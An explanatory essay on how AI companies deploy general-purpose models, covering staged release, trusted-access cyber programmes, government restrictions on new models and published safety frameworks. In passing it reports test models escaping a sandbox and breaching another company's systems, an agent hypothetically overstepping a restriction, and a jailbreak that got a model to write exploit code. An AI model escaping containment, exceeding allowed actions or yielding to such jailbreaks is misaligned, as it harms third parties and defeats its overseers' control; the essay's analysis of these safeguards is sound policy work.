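# Responsible Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models as a Step Toward Safe AGI

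## What it means to deploy a general-purpose model across many products

OpenAI writes in *Product Manager, Integrity*, an advertisement for a job in London, that it ensures responsible use of its AI tools "across all product lines". It calls this "a key part of OpenAI's path towards safely deploying" artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It adds, "Safety is more important to us than unfettered growth." Responsible deployment, in this sense, covers a company's choices about who may use a model, whether the model is safe enough for them, what they may do with it, and how the company monitors for problems afterwards. Anthropic, Google and Meta face the same choices, but OpenAI goes furthest in presenting them as part of the route to AGI.

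The job is narrower than the sentence about AGI suggests. The new manager would build tools to investigate malicious users, detect new kinds of abuse, and stop people from breaking OpenAI's rules across ChatGPT, the API, and the video generator Sora. A second advertisement for the same team, OpenAI's *Product Manager, Sensitive Deployments*, concerns customers such as governments, where privacy constraints and the potential for misuse call for an unusually high standard. The London advertisement lists o3, a model from 2025, among the company's releases, so its wording probably predates OpenAI's current products.

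### One model, many products

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experts nominated by more than 30 countries, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". It notes that developers often adapt them to particular fields. A music generator, by contrast, does one job, so a company that also wants to offer legal research has to build something else.

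Companies use one general model in many products because training a model is very expensive. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Once the model exists, a new product needs mostly ordinary software around it: standing instructions, a screen to type into, connections to other programs, and rules about what the model may do without asking. Each form in which a company offers the model is a product line. A flaw in the model is likely to appear in every product line, but the damage it can do depends on what each product lets the model access or change.

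GPT-6 Astra is an example of one model offered through many products. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) lists personal and business editions of ChatGPT, OpenAI's API, and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon among them.

In a chat app such as ChatGPT, the user is a member of the public with a personal account. In the simplest case, the model produces text and the person decides what to do about it. Users can extend the model's reach by connecting other apps to ChatGPT, and OpenAI offers several levels of permission for this, from asking every time to approving low-risk actions automatically. OpenAI says in its European privacy policy that, to prevent fraud, illegal activity or misuse, it may monitor any content people submit. According to its help pages, whether a personal conversation can also be used to help train future models depends on a setting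 called "Improve the model for everyone".

OpenAI's API lets outside software send requests to the model. The customer is an app builder, a business or programmer making a product on top of someone else's model. One such customer is Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for business customers, a Cognition executive describes fitting Astra into Devin on the day of release. The app builder largely decides what the model can act on. A homework helper might only return text, but OpenAI also lets app builders give a model a hosted computer and a command line for running programs. OpenAI receives the app's requests but has no direct dealings with the person using the app, and may know only what the app passes on about them. Some API customers can also obtain "Zero Data Retention", under which OpenAI does not keep their requests and answers, though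 the company has to approve it and it does not cover every service.

In the business edition, the user is an employee, and the employer's administrator decides much of what the model can reach. For Astra, OpenAI gave administrators controls to limit the model to approved websites and desktop applications, and to manage uploads and downloads. At launch, enterprise access was off until an administrator turned it on. Within those limits, the model can operate the same programs that staff use, including programs with no API. OpenAI does not train its models on data from business, enterprise or educational workspaces unless the customer agrees, so some of the most consequential use contributes nothing directly to training by default.

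A mistake by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may delete a file or break a program, whereas a mistake in a chat produces a bad paragraph. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, and the typical Codex user is a programmer who hands over a job and comes back later. Codex also gives OpenAI more to review than a chat does, because the record includes commands and their results as well as the conversation. OpenAI automatically monitors for misaligned behaviour in all external use of Astra in which the model uses tools, in Codex and elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI combined ordinary chat, its workplace product and Codex in a single desktop app, 9to5Mac reports, so a person can move from asking a question to delegating a day's programming without switching apps.

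Of these products, the personal agent is the most involved in the user's life. OpenAI's version, Dots, launched in September 2026 and ran on Astra at the time. Riley (2026) describes how the agents work in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*. Each has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and can use its owner's laptop with permission. It also works unprompted. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his agent prepared the invoice and held it for his approval. While an agent looks for such opportunities unprompted, it can read from connected apps but cannot send or change anything. Actions that could affect accounts or share information must pass an automatic review.

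The user of a personal agent may have no technical background. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that finds a television has dropped in price since the user bought it, then starts a refund request once the user agrees. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what the agents can do on their own. OpenAI limits the agents to adults on personal plans and lets users pause them at any time, according to its *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI supplies the agent's computer and, Riley reports, runs a monitoring system that can pause or stop an agent over a safety concern. This means OpenAI could in principle see correspondence, purchases and appointments that a person would never think to type into a chat.

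Dots launched on Astra, but in November 2026 OpenAI began sending different tasks to different models, some of which need much less computing power, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Because one product may draw on several models, testing Astra thoroughly would not, by itself, show whether Dots are safe.

### Deployment inside and outside the company

Deploying a model means putting it to use. In external deployment, a company makes the model available to people outside it, whether a few selected organisations or everyone. Internal deployment, use by the company's own staff and systems, generally comes first. For example, OpenAI's employees had Astra for weeks before its launch. OpenAI describes engineers using it to find the cause of slow Codex sessions and marketing staff using it to edit three hours of video. The company's own Dots start investigating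 when someone reports a bug.

Models can harm outsiders before launch, and a definition of deployment that starts on launch day would miss those cases. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was involved. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. It now applies some of its safety requirements to internal development as well as external deployment.

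Externally deployed models can be hosted or open-weight. All the products described so far are hosted, meaning that the model stays on servers belonging to the AI company or a cloud provider, and customers send it requests. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, the long list of numbers that training produces, and anyone can download them and run the model themselves. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, civil society groups and academics, treats these as separate types of release in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The guidance also has categories for models that only insiders and a few testers can use, and for limited research releases.

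Suppose that a month after release, a company discovers that an unusual phrasing gets its model to explain how to make a poison. If the model is hosted, the company can block that phrasing the same afternoon. If that fails, it can switch the model off so that no one else can get the instructions from it. A homework app that relied on the model would then stop working or fall back on an older one, which would inconvenience the app's builder.

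If the company had published the weights, it could take down the download page and release a corrected version, but anyone who had saved the original file could keep running it on their own machine, where the company could not see it. They could also train it further to remove its remaining refusals. Partnership on AI writes that after an open release, the developers will "in effect be unable to decommission" systems that others build with the weights.

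A company that hosts a model can switch it off but cannot take back the answers it has already given, and it loses control of the model if someone steals the weights. Still, hosting matters a great deal for any strategy that relies on fixing problems after release, because the company can impose a fix only on a model it hosts.

### Who can cause harm

Most uses of a general-purpose model involve three parties. The AI company trains the model and decides on its release, the app builder turns it into a product, and the user gives it a task. In ChatGPT, the AI company and the app builder are the same firm. In an outside tutoring app, they are separate firms, and each knows things the other does not. The AI company has tested the model, while the app builder knows that its users are twelve years old. Partnership on AI therefore asks AI companies to document a model's limits and safe use for app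 builders, but still expects app builders to assess the risks of their own setting.

Harm can come from the people who use a model or from the model's own behaviour. Misuse is harm done by people who use a model for bad ends, such as the scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual imagery that Bengio and colleagues describe. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developers and users intend, as when an agent told to tidy a shared folder deletes records that its owner needed, or gets around a restriction to finish its task.

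Misuse and unauthorised actions by the model call for different protections. Checking a customer's identity may keep out a fraudster, but it doesn't prevent an agent from taking unauthorised actions while working for an honest accountant. Requiring the user's approval before a payment helps the accountant but doesn't stop the fraudster, who will simply approve it. OpenAI says it strengthened Astra's protections against both, yet the duties in the London job advertisement that mentions AGI concern only misuse.

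These two don't cover everything that could go wrong, either. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They count as malfunctions both unreliability and the more alarming possible loss of human control over an AI system. Systemic risks, such as the effects on jobs, could arise even if every user were honest and every model followed its instructions.

### What counts as AGI

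There is no agreed test for AGI, and a model could plausibly meet one of the definitions in use but not another. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This is a demanding standard, particularly if it includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. The company's later phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans," is looser because it does not specify at which tasks or by how much. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a scale that grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. It does not require physical work, and it calls a system "competent" AGI when it at least matches the median skilled adult on most other tasks.

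OpenAI's leaders have recently spoken of AGI as near. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June 2026, chief executive Altman and chief scientist Pachocki (2026) wrote that one of the company's goals was to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They also described an earlier phase in which OpenAI became a product company, deploying systems and learning from their use on the way to AGI. Three months later, at the launch of Astra, company president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and that it "might be about this model". Axios reports that he closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", though he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

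Brockman was giving a personal view at a product launch, and OpenAI has defined AGI in more than one way. But if he is right, OpenAI already sells AGI by subscription, whereas the job advertisement describes AGI as a future goal and responsible use of today's products as a step towards it.

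## Staged release: who gets a model, and when

Staged release means widening access to a model in steps, with time between them to find and fix problems. Problems found during that time can delay or change the next step. A company that admits new users in batches only because it is short of servers is not doing a staged release, since it would let everyone in at once if it had enough servers.

A company can stage a release by model size, publishing a small version before the large one, or by user group, starting with people it trusts. It can also give everyone the model but hold back certain abilities. Anthropic, for example, lets the public use Fable 5, a model from June 2026, but passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a different model, so professional biologists can't yet rely on Fable for their work. A company can also stage a release by product. According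 to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models through the API and Codex first, with ChatGPT to follow. It also limited this first stage to selected organisations.

### GPT-2

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs. In February 2019 OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, which had about 1.5 billion. It published a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full model in November.

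Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reports that OpenAI worried about misuse, such as people generating fake news stories. According to MIT Technology Review, the company at first withheld the full GPT-2 model and only in May switched to what it called a staged release. Some AI researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution, and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

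OpenAI could not recall weights once it had published them, so the cautious first step was to publish a weaker model and see what people did with it. It also shared models with partner organisations. In August, it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the rest.

By November 2019, OpenAI's researchers had concluded that people found GPT-2's writing convincing and that someone could adapt the model for misuse with further training. They also thought machine-written text was hard to detect, but they had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. Other groups had released larger language models since August, which weakened the case for waiting. OpenAI kept to its timetable anyway, to give the field a "test case" of a complete staged release, though people still dispute what it showed.

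### Trusted access

A company that hosts a model can choose who uses it and how readily the model refuses each user's requests. In a trusted access programme, the company vets certain users and gives them access to capabilities that it withholds from the public.

These programmes have developed mainly around cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same help from a model. A hospital's security team that has just patched a flaw may want to attack its own server to see whether the patch holds. A gang trying to break into the hospital may send the model a request with the same wording. The company tries to find out who is asking so that it can help the hospital without also helping the gang.

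OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three tiers of access to GPT-5.5, the company's leading model in spring 2026. The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. In the second tier, called Trusted Access for Cyber, vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group, including defenders of critical infrastructure, got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for work such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems with its permission.

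A security worker may first hear of the programme when GPT-5.5 refuses a request as a possible cybersecurity risk and shows a link to the page for joining. OpenAI checks each applicant's identity and looks for evidence that the work is defensive, with stronger verification for GPT-5.5-Cyber. After approval, the automatic filters refuse fewer requests for help with finding flaws, taking malware apart or testing patches. They still block requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

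Members must protect their accounts against phishing because anyone who takes over an account gains its permissions. From June 2026, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resist phishing. OpenAI also monitors for misuse. Its announcement includes no procedure for removing members or appealing against removal, but OpenAI can return an account to the standard safeguards at any time because it hosts the model.

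OpenAI illustrated the tiers with a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. When asked to write code that exploits the flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered a scanner to find affected versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on. When the user then asked to try the exploit on a live web address, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack.

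OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The model that every subscriber was using therefore already had the ability to write the exploit, and its refusals kept the public from using that ability. An attacker could gain access to it by passing the vetting under false pretences or by finding a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

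### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that refusals would not be a sufficient safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview, so it did not release the model to the public. Anthropic said the general-purpose model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected other developers to have models with similar abilities before long, and some of those developers might be less careful. It therefore gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before that happened.

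The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic also admitted other organisations, bringing the total to about 50. The independent software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

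By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. These results are more useful for judging the programme, because Anthropic reported what happened to the flaws after the model found them. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 suspected flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 91% to be real flaws, but only 62% to be high or critical. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched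 75 of them.

Anthropic gave reasons to expect the last number to rise. Maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably issued patches without announcing them. But several told Anthropic they were badly short of people, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

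Anthropic gradually loosened the arrangement. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the company at first bound partners to confidentiality but in May let them publish their findings. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a model like Mythos. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, but different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that in the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. It also set the filters to block many requests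 that were probably harmless, and accepted that this would annoy customers.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google placed a similar but much shorter restriction on Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026 and gave first to a small group of testers concerned with cyber defence. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough. According to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers were next in line, and no date was set for a general launch.

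On 13 October, Google announced access to Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Consumers needed a subscription to the AI Pro or Ultra plan (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*). After the launch, Google kept its Fairwind Program for defenders, which offers governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies early access to advanced models (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*). Google was adding hundreds of partners to the programme (*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*, 2026).

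By December, Google had released other Gemini 4 models, but not all to the same users. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* lists Hydrogen as available to everyone in the Gemini app and Carbon as available there only to Ultra subscribers. Such differences in access depend on how much users pay, and may have more to do with the cost of running the models than with their danger.

### The US government steps in

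In June 2026 the US government began to influence who got new models, and when. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which instructs officials to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting out these measures authorises mandatory licensing.

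Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had been public for three days. The ban included foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the letter gave no specifics about the danger. The letter followed a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls, presumably meaning the risk of the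 models reaching people who should not have them. Another Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The government published little of its reasoning, but one can make a case for acting. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with filters. If someone had found a general way past them, hundreds of millions of people would have had access to abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners. Officials could not be sure at first how general the reported method was.

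The jailbreak was narrow, according to Anthropic, and amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and every one could produce the same exploit. It argued that no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks, so a rule of recalling models over narrow ones would stop practically every new release. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done under a law with a transparent and fair process.

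Many security specialists objected that the order hurt defenders rather than attackers. A defender who had started using Fable on Tuesday lost it on Friday, while attackers kept whatever tools they already had. More than 300 specialists signed an open letter, among them Alex Stamos and Bruce Schneier, along with executives from Google, Nvidia and Adobe. They argued that taking the best tools from defenders without good reason was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly.

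On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

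Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners that officials had approved, the first such request to an American AI company before a release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", The Decoder reports. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that, in practice, OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. About 20 companies were in the first group, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

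OpenAI complied but said publicly that it disliked the arrangement. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, had not reached the company's highest threshold for cyber danger. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. The government cleared a wide release on 8 July, after testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

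Legal critics concentrated on the lack of rules. An essay for the Harvard Law Review describes export law as "a strained fit" for what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic. One obvious route would have been to list model weights as a controlled item, but in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have done so. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after customers had started to rely on the model. An article in Just Security, by contrast, sees the executive order as useful groundwork, because any mandatory system would need a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, but it criticizes the order for leaving the review voluntary.

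It is doubtful that the review was fully voluntary. OpenAI described its own restriction as a request it had chosen to meet, but it agreed two weeks after Anthropic's best models disappeared overnight. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in August and declined to publish it.

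### When staging helps

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, argues that staged release matters more the weaker a company's other protections are. A company gains little from starting with a narrow release if its tests reliably bring out a model's dangerous abilities, it leaves a margin for error, its safeguards hold up against jailbreaks, and it catches misuse as it happens. Such a company already knows what it is releasing and can stop people from abusing it. Stein-Perlman's impression was that no company did all of this very well.

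He was writing before any model had shown warning signs of dangerous abilities, and he thought staging was a lower priority than most other safety measures. New models were usually only slightly better than those already on sale, so releasing them in stages would do little to make the change more gradual. He expected staging to matter more once a fairly small improvement could make catastrophic misuse possible. He tentatively recommended launching a leading model without two features that extend what it can do: fine-tuning, which lets customers train it further, and powerful scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Alternatively, a company could limit fuller access to trusted users, or to a group of other users small enough to monitor closely, provided that it did monitor them.

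Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits this account well. The company said it lacked adequate safeguards, restricted the model, built better safeguards and then released Fable 5. But staging may not make up for weak testing, because a company that is bad at finding a model's dangers before release may also be bad at noticing them during a preview, particularly if it picked the participants for their good character. Security teams at Cisco and JPMorganChase can show whether the safeguards get in the way of honest work, which OpenAI said was one thing it wanted to learn from the GPT-5.6 preview, but they are unlikely to show how a criminal would use the model. To find that out, a company still needs people who attack the model deliberately.

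How much staging achieves also depends on how long it lasts, and recent restrictions have been much shorter than GPT-2's.

| Model | Restriction began | Wider access | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, when Fable 5 brought a comparable model to the public | 9 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 8 July 2026, when the government cleared it | 12 days |
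| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

Two weeks is enough time to improve a filter, as Anthropic did in June, but not to repair much of the world's software. The staged-release intervals for GPT-5.6 and Argon were both shorter than the average time maintainers took to patch a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, even before counting the time users take to install the patch. Thirteen days may have been reasonable if Google restricted Argon to check its safeguards. It was a very brief head start for defenders, although those in the Fairwind Program may get earlier access to later models too.

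### Who gets to choose

A restricted release also gives power to whoever gets access. Several of Glasswing's launch partners were among the richest companies in the world, and for weeks they had a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI did not name the approved organisations or even say what kinds of organisation they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

The worry is greater when a government has a say. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that under secret rules an administration could count the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It could also delay one company's model while allowing a competitor's. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank has no evidence that either has happened. But critics told Roytburg and Nolan that the system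 had no published criteria and no appeal, so a company treated this way would have trouble proving it or doing anything about it.

Supporters of restriction reply that releasing to everyone at once isn't neutral either, because it favours attackers. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and can use it the day a model finds it, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a repair, test it and get it to every user. Defenders can catch up only if some of them get access first. Anthropic adds that this benefits more people than the partners, because a repair to Firefox or a major operating system protects everyone who uses it.

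This is a good argument for giving a model early to people who maintain software that many others depend on, but a much weaker one for keeping secret which customers were chosen and why. Publishing the criteria and an end date would not hinder the defenders. Attackers would learn little from a list of approved organisations, since they can assume that Microsoft is looking for flaws in Windows.

The argument from lead time also depends on early access going to the people who have to make the repairs. That is true for Mozilla or Microsoft, but much open-source software relies on volunteers, who in spring 2026 were receiving reports of flaws faster than they could deal with them. Another 150 organisations with access to Mythos Preview would find more flaws, but those volunteers needed more people to write and test the patches.

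## Deciding that a model is safe enough to release

Before a company widens access to a model, it has to decide that the model is safe enough for its new users. The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they make this decision. The frameworks deal with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Other rules and tests cover everyday harms like fraud or bad medical advice.

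OpenAI defines levels of dangerous capability in advance and specifies the protections each level requires. Anthropic did much the same until February 2026. It now publishes a general argument every few months about how much risk its models pose and why it thinks the risk is worth taking.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm. It adds an ability to this list only if the ability can be measured and has a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion failed these tests in 2025, so OpenAI now handles political manipulation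 through other policies.

Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
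| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

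Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model must have such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The 2025 framework gives examples of suitable safeguards only for High models. OpenAI committed to halt further development of Critical models until it had specified a safeguard standard for them.

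OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand to signal that the model may have reached High or Critical. OpenAI can add slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the results and judges whether the model has reached either level. If it has, the group also needs a report on the safeguards that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, and how well those protections work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger protections.

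The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the chief executive's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI applies the framework to new models, and also to existing ones when it significantly changes how it deploys them and the old safety reports no longer fit, for instance when it lets customers train a model further. This is a sensible rule for a company with so many product lines, since a model that is safe in a chat window may not be safe with its own computer and access to someone's email. When OpenAI launched Dots on Astra, it added an appendix about the agents to Astra's system card.

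### Anthropic's published argument

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not provide adequate safeguards in time. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, for some of its models. To meet that standard, it built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

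Anthropic (2026) explained why it gave up this approach when it announced version 3.0 in February. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

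Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. A report from the research organisation RAND had found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Instead, it replaced both the higher levels and its old promise to pause, a decision that is still disputed.

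Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still contains thresholds, such as a model that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. But the policy no longer ties each threshold to a fixed list of controls. Anthropic instead describes what a developer should be able to argue once a model reaches the threshold. For example, if a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon, the developer should have a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry and separately lists what it plans to do regardless of other companies' actions.

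Anthropic makes the argument in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. For each kind of catastrophe, staff set out the evidence about what the models can do, the protections in place and the risk that remains. They also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide on deployment. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. At least 200 employees receive the full text and could object if the public version were misleading.

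Anthropic releases new models without waiting for the next Risk Report. It publishes a system card at release, and adds an analysis of the model's risks if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed.

The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for better protections. One goal is to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as binding, though it says it will try not to weaken them merely because it has missed them. It had met two of the goals by April 2026, including launching research projects on unusually strong security (Anthropic, 2026).

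External review is the newest part of the policy and so far the least demanding. Anthropic must obtain a review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. In February, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require a review, though it was running pilots. Since April, the Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

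The timing limits what reviewers can do. They receive the report within a week of the board, after the chief executive has approved it, and have 30 days to comment. They can publish a harsh review but cannot stop a release. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

### How the approaches compare

Thresholds make it harder for a company to lower its standards when a promising model is nearly ready, but only if the test results are clear. Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that the results are often unclear. A company can weigh mixed evidence in an overall argument, but if it wants to release a model, it can usually write an argument that supports release, and outsiders can't tell in advance what finding would stop the release.

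In practice, the difference is smaller than the documents suggest. OpenAI's advisory group makes what the company calls a holistic judgement rather than applying test scores mechanically. Anthropic still needs to know whether a model has crossed the automated-research threshold, because that can trigger an external review. It revised the definition in April and July, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

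Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, combines the two methods. It defines Critical Capability Levels in advance. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before an external launch. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta starts from particular catastrophes and assesses how far a model would help someone cause them. If the model would help significantly, Meta keeps it in-house until the company has reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable the catastrophe and Meta cannot prevent this, Meta stops development. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for which abilities to track.

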